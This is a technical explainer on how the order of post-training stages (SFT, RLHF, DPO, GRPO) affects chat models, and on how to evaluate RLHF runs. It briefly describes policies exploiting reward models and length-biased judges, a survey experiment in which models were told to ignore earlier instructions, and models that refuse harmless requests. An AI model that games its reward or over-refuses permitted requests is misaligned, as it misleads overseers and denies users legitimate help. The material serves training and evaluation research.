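Most chat models go through several stages of training, and the developer has to choose their order. If Lambert was right about path dependency, two models trained on the same data and objectives can end up different because the stages came in a different order. Under ideal conditions, though, two rounds of RLHF produce the same model in either order. Real training departs from those conditions in a few specific ways, each of which can make the order matter.

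### When the order makes no difference

Suppose a developer has two fixed reward models, $r_1$ for helpfulness and $r_2$ for harmlessness, and trains the policy on one and then the other. Each stage reaches its exact optimum, and the second stage uses the policy from the first as its reference model. The exact solution from the first section then applies twice:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r_1/\beta_1}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta_2} \propto \pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right).$$

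Because the exponents add, training on harmlessness first would give the same $\pi_2$. However many stages there are, their order does not change the final policy. Here is the three-answer example with a second reward and β = 1 throughout.

| Answer | Start | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | After helpfulness only | After harmlessness only | After both, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
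| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to these conditions in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two fixed sets of comparisons, one after the other, in both orders. Each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference. After every stage they measured the margin, which is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, using the original model as the reference.

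If the derivation holds, the margin after both stages should equal the sum of the changes from each stage alone. On the helpfulness pairs, training on harmlessness alone changed the margin by −0.51 and training on helpfulness alone changed it by +0.73, for a sum of 0.22. The table compares such sums with the margins that Bhandari and colleagues measured after both stages.

| Preference | Sum of the separate effects | Final margin when its stage came first | Final margin when its stage came second |
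|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |

Every sum is within about 0.2 of the measured margins. The order made the most difference to coherence, but that gap of 0.3 could be chance. Bhandari and colleagues describe the fall in the helpfulness margin from 0.73 to 0.23 after harmlessness training as partial forgetting. The sums suggest instead that the two sets of preferences conflict, since the helpfulness margin ended up nearly as low when helpfulness training came last. However, these margins come from the probabilities of fixed answers, so the text the models write could still differ between the orders.

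### What makes the order matter

Many developers keep the original SFT model as the reference in every stage. The optimum of the second stage is then $\pi_0\,e^{r_2/\beta_2}$, which does not contain $r_1$. In the example, the final model would match the "harmlessness only" column if harmlessness came last and the "helpfulness only" column if helpfulness did. Real runs stop before the optimum, so some of the first stage's effect remains, but training longer in the second stage removes more of it. A developer can avoid this by adding the first reward to the second stage's reward, which gives the last column again.

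Using the previous policy as the reference also avoids the problem, but repeated rounds on the same reward then compound its effect, so over-optimisation can build up even when the change in each round looks modest.

Order matters more when one of the stages is SFT, because the optimum of SFT is the demonstrators' distribution whatever model it starts from. RLHF after SFT reweights that distribution. If SFT is instead run last and reaches its optimum, it removes the reweighting from RLHF.

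Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that most American Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. With SFT they produced eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with the Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99%, then trained each version again on a new mixture of opinions. A second round of SFT made all eleven even-handed when between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic. After DPO on an evenly balanced set, each version's agreement with the Democratic answers stayed close to its earlier level.

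The derivation predicts both results. Evenly divided labels give the two answers the same score, and equal scores multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so DPO leaves their ratio unchanged. DPO needed a clear majority of opinions from the other side to bring a strongly partisan model back to the middle.

Liu and colleagues also swapped the order of DPO and GRPO after an initial SFT stage. The final model exaggerated an imbalance in the training opinions less when GRPO came last. But in that comparison only the last stage used the unbalanced opinions, so the swap also changed which algorithm was used to train on them. Models that went straight from SFT to GRPO also exaggerated the imbalance less than models that went straight from SFT to DPO, which suggests that much of the effect came from the algorithm rather than the order.

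Fresh labels also make the order of training matter, because people can compare only the answers that the current policy writes. If people compared 1,000 random pairs of answers from the original model in the three-answer example, about 320 pairs would set answer C against a different answer. After harmlessness training, only about 100 would, so the next reward model would have a poorer estimate of C's score. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the change in the mix of pairs can even alter the ranking.

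Finite sampling can make a stage irreversible in practice. Suppose an answer starts at a probability of 1%, and its reward is 7 lower than that of every other answer for harmlessness but 9 higher for helpfulness. With β = 1 and exact optimisation, its final probability is 7% in either order. If helpfulness comes first, 10,000 samples at the starting probability will include the answer about 100 times, so training can raise its probability. If harmlessness comes first, its probability falls to about 0.000009. It then has a 9% chance of appearing at all in the next 10,000 samples, so the helpfulness stage would usually leave its probability that low.

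A stage that narrows the policy's answers can therefore limit the stage after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO had so little effect after DPO because DPO had made the model very confident. The stage that narrows answers most seems to vary between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations, for OLMo-2 models writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 15% and DPO by 26%. Developers should measure the variety of answers after each stage of their own run instead of assuming that SFT reduces it most.

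### Repeated rounds of human feedback

Reward models become outdated as the policy changes, so some developers repeat the whole cycle of labelling and training. Anthropic described an early version in its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Crowdworkers compared answers from the best current policies. The researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those to train new policies, repeating the cycle about once a week. When the amount of data was held equal, a policy whose data included the later comparisons did better than one trained only on the earliest kind.

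A developer can start each round from the last policy or restart from the same SFT model. Restarting takes more computation, but earlier rounds then affect the new policy only through the data, not also through the weights. An error in an early reward model does less lasting harm this way, because the developer can drop the bad comparisons or outweigh them with new ones in the next round.

Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023) shows that a model can lose a skill between rounds. Meta produced five successive RLHF versions of the chat model as new batches of human comparisons arrived. The first four used only rejection sampling, which is SFT on the answers that best-of-n sampling selects. The fifth added PPO. At first, each version learned only from answers that the previous version had written. The third version improved overall but was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming verse. Meta then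 began to also include the best answers from all earlier versions.

Exact reweighting could have caused this loss of rhyming ability only if the reward model gave rhymes low scores. But rejection sampling trains the model only on the answers in its sample. If few of a round's prompts ask for poems, little in that round's data maintains the model's ability to write them. Meta noticed the problem by reading the poems and reported no measurement, so the case is a useful warning but weak evidence about how common such losses are.

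Meta's later report on Llama 3 (2024) describes six rounds, each with new preference data, SFT and DPO. Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is one of the fuller public accounts of current practice with human labels. He says that companies deliver comparisons in weekly batches and that a typical contract lasts about six weeks. Developers use the first batches to correct the instructions and often discard much of that data. They hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. Teams without a working training pipeline may have to keep buying comparisons of answers from models they do not trust.

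Lambert adds that nobody has released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He says many new teams instead use AI feedback or existing reward models. The open recipes from Nvidia and Amazon are consistent with this, since each has one RLHF stage with a fixed reward model among several stages with verifiable rewards. Outsiders therefore mostly don't know how many rounds of human feedback the largest developers now run, or how much each round adds.

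### What the Constitutional AI plot shows

Lambert originally illustrated path dependency with a plot from Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper (2022). It plots harmlessness against helpfulness for 52-billion-parameter models at different points during reinforcement learning. Both are measured as Elo ratings (the system used for chess players) from crowdworkers' comparisons. Models trained on human feedback lost some harmlessness as they became more helpful. Models trained with AI judgements of harmlessness were less harmful at the same level of helpfulness.

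The plot is good evidence that the balance between the two qualities changes during a run, so the result depends on when the developer stops. It is not evidence of path dependence as defined earlier, because it does not compare two runs that use the same data and objectives in a different order. The constitutional models learned from different harmlessness labels and started from a model already trained with SFT on answers revised according to the principles. Either difference could explain why the curves separate.

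The gradual shape of the curves also isn't evidence that the order of the stages matters, because small updates produce a gradual curve even where the order makes no difference, as in the exact example above. The vertical axis also reflects Anthropic's instruction to crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which lowered the ratings of models that avoided harm by refusing to engage.

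### Supervised fine-tuning before or after reinforcement learning

Experiments that reverse the order of two stages provide better evidence. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT on worked solutions and with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and tested every combination on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
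| SFT only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT with a KL penalty | 38.3 |

Reinforcement learning followed by SFT scored ten points lower than SFT alone, which scored about 47. If SFT had merely erased the effects of reinforcement learning, the scores should have been about the same, so the reinforcement learning made SFT work worse. Fu and colleagues attribute this to lost plasticity, a reduced ability to learn from further training. Reinforcement learning had left the policy with very low entropy. SFT then raised the entropy sharply as the score dropped, and the entropy stopped changing after about 90 steps, whereas in a fresh model it kept falling.

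That explanation is plausible but untested. The solutions came from other models, and a policy that put nearly all its probability on its own way of writing them would have started with a very high loss. Gentler SFT might have done less damage, as it did in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues. But Fu and colleagues tuned the settings of each method, and the 15-point gap between the two orders is too large to dismiss as noise. Their own method avoids the choice of order by applying both losses at once, with weights that depend on the policy's entropy, and it averaged 59.1.

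Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar asymmetry with on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and a larger teacher model supplies a training signal for every token. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and tested it on mathematics and science.

When reinforcement learning came first, the small model fell from 38.5% to 28.4% during distillation, about the same score as a model distilled without earlier reinforcement learning (29.2%). When distillation came first, models finished between 38.5% and 43.1%. The two orders used different sets of problems in each position, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order. Still, the result is what one would expect if distillation, like SFT, has a target that does not depend on the starting point. The distilled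 model moved towards the teacher's distribution and lost what it had gained from reinforcement learning.

Acikgoz and colleagues also compared SFT and distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning. The SFT group began with slightly higher accuracy. After 260 steps, the SFT models scored between 33.4% and 36.8%, and every distilled model scored higher. Differences in entropy did not explain this, since some of the SFT models started with higher entropy and still finished lower.

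These experiments used verifiable rewards, but the argument about the optimum of SFT applies equally to human preferences. A developer who needs to add demonstrations after RLHF, for example to teach a new format, should mix in some of the policy's own good answers or repeat a short RLHF stage afterwards.

### RLHF first or last?

Developers usually start with SFT, but they disagree about where to put RLHF among the later stages. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gives the typical order for reasoning models as SFT, optionally DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It also notes that some teams alternate between SFT and reinforcement learning.

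In Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues put RLHF straight after SFT, then trained the model on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order. They found that RLHF made answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for useful reasoning within a limited answer length. It also raised scores in mathematics and code, although its prompts included neither. They moved from general to specialised training so that generic habits would not overwrite specialised skills.

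They also expected the later stages to preserve the earlier gains. In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training data, so old behaviour continues to appear and is still rewarded if it is useful. They kept the prompts for different stages separate and argue that the rewards mostly agree, since people and programs both reward accurate answers. They add that forgetting can still happen when rewards conflict sharply, as when one stage rewards brevity and another detailed reasoning.

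Putting RLHF early also lets later stages repair its damage. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse at exact instruction following during RLHF, but its score rose from 70.8 before RLHF to 90.2 by the end of training.

Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe puts RLHF last, after seven other stages. Chang and colleagues order the stages mainly by how easily a policy can exploit each reward. Tests of mathematics and code are hard to cheat, so they come first. A reward model for open-ended answers is the easiest to exploit, so it comes last, which leaves less time for its errors to do harm. Instruction following comes early even though a language model judges it, because the policy could already do most of what that judge rewards and had little to gain from exploiting it.

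Chang and colleagues do not claim that this order protects earlier gains, since every stage updates the same parameters. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, fell from 67.8 to 65.6 over the two stages after coding-agent training. The team tested one part of the order and found that instruction-following training produced larger gains when it started from the checkpoint after reasoning training than from the SFT checkpoint.

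*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar plan, with a short RLHF stage after three stages of mostly verifiable rewards. The developers wanted to extract as much reasoning ability as possible before training on style and preferences. *Thomson* (2026) describes the opposite order, with two DPO stages to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The developers chose DPO because further SFT had quickly damaged the model's general abilities, even with a broad mixture of data, and because DPO was an efficient way to teach output formats and the model's identity.

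None of these accounts includes a run with RLHF at the opposite end of training, so they are more a record of sensible engineering choices than evidence that one order is better. Early RLHF makes sense when the reward model is reliable and the SFT model gives rambling answers, because shorter answers reduce the compute needed for all the later stages. Late RLHF makes sense when the reward model is weak or the final tone of the answers matters most, since no later stage can then weaken the human preferences the model has learned. A developer can also run a short early stage to remove repetition and another at the end.

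### Checkpoints that score alike but learn differently

Developers usually use test scores to decide whether a checkpoint is ready for the next stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that models with equal scores can differ in a way that appears only with further training.

Lu and colleagues started from a version of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a single source: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, documents about how AI systems ought to behave, or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests,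 and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They repeated the main comparison with three random seeds.

After SFT, the web and safety copies were within about a point of each other on general ability and instruction following. The web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. DPO rewarded helpfulness and did nothing to maintain refusal, so refusals then fell in both copies, though the size of the drop differed.

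| Test of harmful requests | Refusals lost, web copy | Refusals lost, safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The safety copy therefore started slightly lower and finished about seven points higher. The average gap in losses was 8.2 points, about nine times its standard deviation across seeds. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference between the copies after SFT is weak evidence that they were equal. But the small difference Lu and colleagues observed favoured the web copy, so it cannot explain the result.

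Mathematics and the other web text gave no protection, but the synthetic educational text gave some. The documents about AI behaviour contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, yet had almost no overall effect, so the safety copy was probably not just repeating stock refusals. DPO changed the weights of the web and safety copies by almost exactly the same amount, so the result can't be explained by DPO having barely altered the safety copy.

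The clearest evidence of path dependence is an experiment in which only the order changed. Two more copies were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, one with the safety text last and the other with it first. During DPO, the copy with safety last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three tests in the table. The copy with safety first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7, an average of 15 points more.

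The effect appeared with GRPO as well as DPO. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach the original web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, they lost 18.2 and 10.5 points. When Lu and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the losses were 9.1 and 6.8 points. This gap was smaller, but the training run was also smaller. The web copy also lost more refusal in Pythia, another one-billion-parameter model, although the Pythia copies were less well matched after SFT.

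The effect shrank quickly as the last batch of text became a smaller part of the model's total reading.

| Tokens read before the last 500 million | Share of earlier reading | Refusals saved by the safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The value for 504 billion tokens is uncertain because the standard deviation across seeds was 4.5 points. Using less text at the 49-billion-token checkpoint produced a similar pattern, with a clear effect at 50 million tokens and almost none at 5 million. A few hundred million tokens of safety text would therefore probably do nothing for a fully trained model. A last pretraining mixture that makes up a few percent of the total would be in the range where the effect was clear, but Lu and colleagues tested only one-billion-parameter models.

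The safety copy also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety copy had kept a broad tendency to refuse, rather than a better ability to distinguish which requests to refuse.

Liu and colleagues found a related effect in their survey experiments. They took models that had come to favour Democratic answers by different routes and told each one to ignore its earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched to the Republican answer on 39% of the questions concerned, compared with 14% for those that had favoured Democratic answers from the start. These models had learned from different mixtures of opinions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect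 of order as Lu and colleagues' comparison does.

Lambert proposed a different kind of path dependence, in which RLHF might succeed because it leads the model along a good path. Lu and colleagues found that an earlier part of the path can determine how much RLHF damages a behaviour that its reward does not measure.

### How to test for path dependence

A developer can test for order effects by starting two runs from the same SFT checkpoint, one with stage A before stage B and the other with B before A. Each stage needs the same prompts, number of updates and learning rates in both runs. A learning rate that declines over the whole run would give whichever stage came first a larger effect. The labels and reward models should stay fixed at first, because fresh labels would give the two runs different data. A second pair of runs with fresh labels can then show how much refreshing them adds to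 the effect.

Two further runs, with A alone and B alone, make the results easier to interpret. For DPO, the developer can add the changes in margin from these two runs, as in the comparison with the results of Bhandari and colleagues. If both orders come close to the sum, any loss on one objective comes from a conflict between the preferences, and changing the order will not remove it. If one order falls well short of the sum, either the first stage interfered with the second or the second overwrote the first. The developer can tell which by scoring both objectives after each stage.

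Each order needs to be run with several seeds, because two runs in the same order also give different results. With the 4.5-point standard deviation that Lu and colleagues found at 504 billion tokens, three matched pairs of runs are too few to distinguish a three-point effect from zero. An observed difference of that size would need about twelve pairs to pass the usual 5% threshold. Most developers cannot run that many full training sequences, but they can compare orders on a smaller model or with shorter stages, then test at full size only the effects that were large in the smaller test.

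To find differences that ordinary tests miss, the developer can take two or three checkpoints with similar scores but different training histories and give each the same short run of preference training. It is most informative to measure behaviours that the reward does not measure, such as refusal, factual accuracy or exact formatting. The developer should record how far each checkpoint's scores on these behaviours fall as well as the final scores, because a high final score may only reflect a high starting one. If one checkpoint's scores fall much less than the others' across several seeds, it is the safer choice for the full run.

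## Judging whether the training worked

After training, the developer has to compare the model with several alternatives to decide whether RLHF was worth doing. Each comparison rules out a different explanation for an apparent gain.

### Which models to compare

The simplest test compares the RLHF model with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from. Judges compare the two models' answers to new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. If they do not prefer the RLHF model's answers, the run has failed. A preference for those answers shows that RLHF improved the model, though spending the same money another way might have improved it more.

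RLHF greatly improved Rufus-Air's creative writing on Arena-Hard v2, but Chang and colleagues report that its final score of 53.0% was still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, a chat model released by the developers of the pretrained model that both are built on.

Comparing RLHF with further SFT on the same budget shows whether the gain came from RLHF or from more work on the model. For the SFT baseline, the people who would have compared answers spend the same number of hours writing or correcting demonstrations, and training uses about the same amount of computation. Both methods also need equal tuning. Lambert's book recommends trying about ten learning rates for a new pretrained model, then running the best settings with several random seeds and keeping the strongest result. If runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five is on average 1.2 points better than a typical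 run, so a developer who keeps the best of five RLHF runs but runs SFT only once gives RLHF an unfair advantage. The summarisation and InstructGPT experiments did not include an SFT baseline with a matched budget, and Chang and colleagues do not report one for their RLHF stage.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one that the same reward model scores highest, shows whether the fault lies in the reward or in the optimisation. If people prefer the best-of-n answers to the starting model's ordinary ones but do not prefer the trained model's, the reward model can identify better answers but training failed to make the model produce them. If they prefer neither, the reward model is poor or the starting model's answers vary too little. The test before training should have revealed either problem.

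*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 on versions of LLaMA 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF beat SFT at both summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. Best-of-16 beat RLHF on summaries but did worse on instructions. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why this ranking differed between the tasks or test further SFT with the same budget.

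An RLHF-trained policy can be acceptable even if it performs slightly worse than best-of-n, because best-of-n takes more compute to use. Nemotron-Cascade's policy generated about 800,000 answers during RLHF. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per question, so its extra answers would exceed that total after about 53,000 questions.

The developer should also try the SFT model at several sampling temperatures, since a lower one may bring some of the same gain as RLHF without further training.

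### How many judgements are enough

If $n$ independent comparisons give a win rate of $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A win rate of 55% from 1,000 comparisons has a 95% margin of error of 3.1 points, so the true rate is probably between 52% and 58%. With 300 comparisons the margin would be 5.6 points, and the same result could be due to chance. Detecting a small improvement takes far more comparisons than detecting a large one.

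| True win rate | Gap on the Bradley–Terry scale | Comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 85 |

These figures assume a different prompt for every comparison. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons instead come from five judgements on each of 200 prompts, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. They are then equivalent to only about 455 independent comparisons, and the margin grows to 4.6 points.

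How the developer counts ties can change the win rate more than sampling error does. A trained model that wins 45% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 35% has a win rate of 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 56% if ties are excluded, and 65% if ties count as wins. The developer should choose a rule before seeing the results and report the numbers of wins, ties and losses.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also inflates that score. If none of ten checkpoints is better than the starting model, and each is compared with it 1,000 times, the highest-scoring one will still show a win rate of about 52.4% on average. There is also roughly a 22% chance that at least one will look significantly better. Judging the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias.

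Automatic tests often compare every model with a fixed opponent, which makes gains hard to interpret. Arena-Hard v2, for example, uses an early version of GPT-4. On this benchmark, RLHF raised Rufus-Air's score by 6.0 points on hard prompts (from 83.1%) and by 14.4 points on creative writing (from 38.6%). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the trained model would beat its starting checkpoint about 62% of the time on hard prompts and 64% on creative writing, so the two improvements are almost the same size. Comparing the two checkpoints directly would measure these win rates without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

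### When longer answers look like better ones

Lambert complained about inflated AlpacaEval scores as part of what he called the chattiness paradox in Interconnects in 2024. He argued that preference training could make models more useful, but that many developers used it mainly to raise these scores.

He blamed the training data. In most popular preference datasets of the time, GPT-4 judged which answer was better, and it favours long answers in a style like its own. Training on its choices made that style more common, and a GPT-4 judge then gave the model higher scores for it. He argued that the KL penalty does not reliably prevent this, because a model has enough parameters to change a great deal while staying close to the reference model on the text where developers measure the divergence.

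Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easily the length of answers could change such a score. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The researchers asked models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Standard, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
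|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

When a sentence in the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to write more, the judge preferred the resulting answers to the model's ordinary ones 64% of the time, without any training. An RLHF run with the same win rate from this judge might have taught the model only to write more.

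The correction comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the general difference between the two models, $\Delta\ell$ the difference in length between their answers, $s$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of the prompt. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ measure how much length and difficulty matter. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero to get the corrected win rate. For example, if $\theta = 0.1$, $\phi = 0.6$, difficulty has no effect, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponent's, the ordinary win rate is 64% and the corrected one is 52%.

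Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with ChatBotArena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length. But the correction is incomplete, since Claude 2.1's corrected score was still 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. It also adjusts only for length and may remove credit for extra detail that readers wanted.

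More recent projects handle the problem differently. Nemotron-Cascade corrects for style, and Rufus-Air penalizes length. The penalty makes it less likely that length explains Rufus-Air's gains, but Chang and colleagues relied on a single automatic judge and reported no human comparisons for the RLHF stage. According to Lambert's book, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 passed over checkpoints that language-model judges rated higher for chat and chose one that scored better on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

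The public votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, are also an imperfect standard because, as Dubois and colleagues note, internet users may respond to surface features and miss factual errors. A developer's own evaluation is more informative if the judges resemble the intended users.

Paying people to judge every checkpoint is expensive, so most teams will use a language model for some of the judging. To test whether its judgments are independent of the reward model's, they can run it on a few hundred pairs of answers that people have also judged, and look at the pairs where the reward model and the people disagree. If the language model agrees with the reward model on most of those, it shares many of the reward model's errors and should not be used to decide whether the run succeeded. The language model should also judge every pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer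 in a fifth of pairs, and chooses at random in the rest, would give a 60% win rate to whichever model's answers came first.

### New kinds of prompts

Kirk and colleagues tested whether the gains from RLHF carry over to unfamiliar prompts. They asked the models trained on Reddit posts to summarise news articles. They tested the instruction-following models on two new sets of instructions, AlpacaEval and a set of requests with several steps that often build on each other.

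RLHF beat SFT on all of these tests, but its advantage did not always grow on less familiar prompts. Compared with their scores on familiar prompts, both methods lost about as much on news articles and AlpacaEval, while RLHF lost much less on the multi-step instructions. In direct comparisons, RLHF's advantage also grew slightly on AlpacaEval, where its win rate over SFT was about 3.5 points higher than on familiar prompts. The evidence for the common claim that RLHF generalises better than SFT therefore comes mainly from one difficult test judged by GPT-4.

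The best-of-16 results help explain the drop on news articles. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, probably in part because the people who labelled the news summaries disagreed more. Best-of-16's performance fell as much as the SFT model's did. Kirk and colleagues infer that the reward model still worked and that the SFT model's summaries were the problem. A developer can use the same comparison to find which model fails on new prompts.

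### Loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues measured variety by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and comparing their wording, their meaning and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT summaries in wording and meaning, but there was no clear difference in how often they contradicted one another. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Best-of-16 did not, so the reward model alone cannot explain this effect.

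They tried to recover variety by raising the KL penalty, but this lowered both quality and variety. In the exact solution, a larger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, so real training evidently did not reach the optimum. Their measures also showed no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. The size of the loss in ordinary chat therefore remained unclear.

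A later paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites a study by GX-Chen and colleagues, which states in its title that KL-regularised reinforcement learning "Is Designed to Mode Collapse" (settle on a few kinds of output).

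The exact solution shows one way this can happen. Suppose two stories are equally good, but the reference model writes the first nine times as often. Equal rewards preserve that ratio at any β. If the reward model mistakenly scores the first story 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the ratio rises to about 66 to 1.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be preferable for writing stories, searching for a model's weaknesses, or producing many candidates to choose from. A developer can ask for 16 answers to each of a few dozen open-ended prompts and have people count the distinct, usable ideas. Counting only usable ideas prevents a model from scoring well by writing varied nonsense.

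### Benchmarks, calibration and refusals

Tests of knowledge and reasoning can reveal damage that readers don't notice, but their scores vary between runs of the same model. Lambert's book gives the standard deviations that the Olmo 3 team measured, including 1.48 points for GPQA, 0.88 for IFEval and 0.22 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference between two models varies more than either score, so with one run each, a change needs to exceed about 4 points on GPQA or 0.6 on MMLU to be clear. Rufus-Air scored 90.0 on AIME 2025 in one evaluation and 88.3 in another, with no training in between.

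A developer who checks 14 independent benchmarks at the 5% level has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Rerunning the evaluations that show a fall takes less compute than repeating the training. Lambert adds that a drop of 10 to 20 points on a normally stable test such as MMLU usually means something in the training setup is broken.

Benchmark gains can mislead too. The paper on Tülu 3, another open model, reports that the prompts in UltraFeedback include TruthfulQA questions. A model trained on UltraFeedback may therefore improve on TruthfulQA without becoming more truthful in general.

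A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues note that pretrained models are often well calibrated but may lose this in RLHF, which shifts probability towards the answers that were already more likely. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions and is right on 70% of them. If the reward model always scores that answer 1 point higher than the alternatives, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives it a probability of about 95%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. Developers can check calibration by grouping questions with known answers by the model's confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Any confidence statements that users see, such as "I'm 90% sure", need the same test.

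Testing refusals requires two sets of prompts, one of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that look harmful, because a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing everything. An overall win rate will rarely reveal that a model refuses too much. If harmless requests that look harmful make up 2% of prompts, and the trained model goes from winning half of them to refusing and losing them all, its overall win rate falls by only one point, which is well within the margin of error for 1,000 comparisons.

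### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Condition that has probably failed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays flat from the start | The starting model sometimes gives good answers, and the reward model separates them from bad ones | Read groups of answers to the same prompt and measure the spread of their scores |
| Reward rises but people's preference falls | The reward model is accurate on the answers the policy now writes | Have people compare earlier checkpoints, and compare answers of similar length |
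| An automatic judge sees a gain but people do not | The judge is independent of the reward model | Examine pairs on which people and the reward model disagree |
| The trained model does no better than best-of-n | The optimiser passes on what the reward model has learned | Look at the KL divergence, β, the learning rate and the length of the run |
| The trained model does no better than further SFT | Comparisons add something to demonstrations | Repeat the test for variation among the starting model's answers |
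| Quality collapses on new prompts | The training prompts are varied enough, and the reward model can score answers to new ones | Try best-of-n on the new prompts, and label some fresh comparisons |
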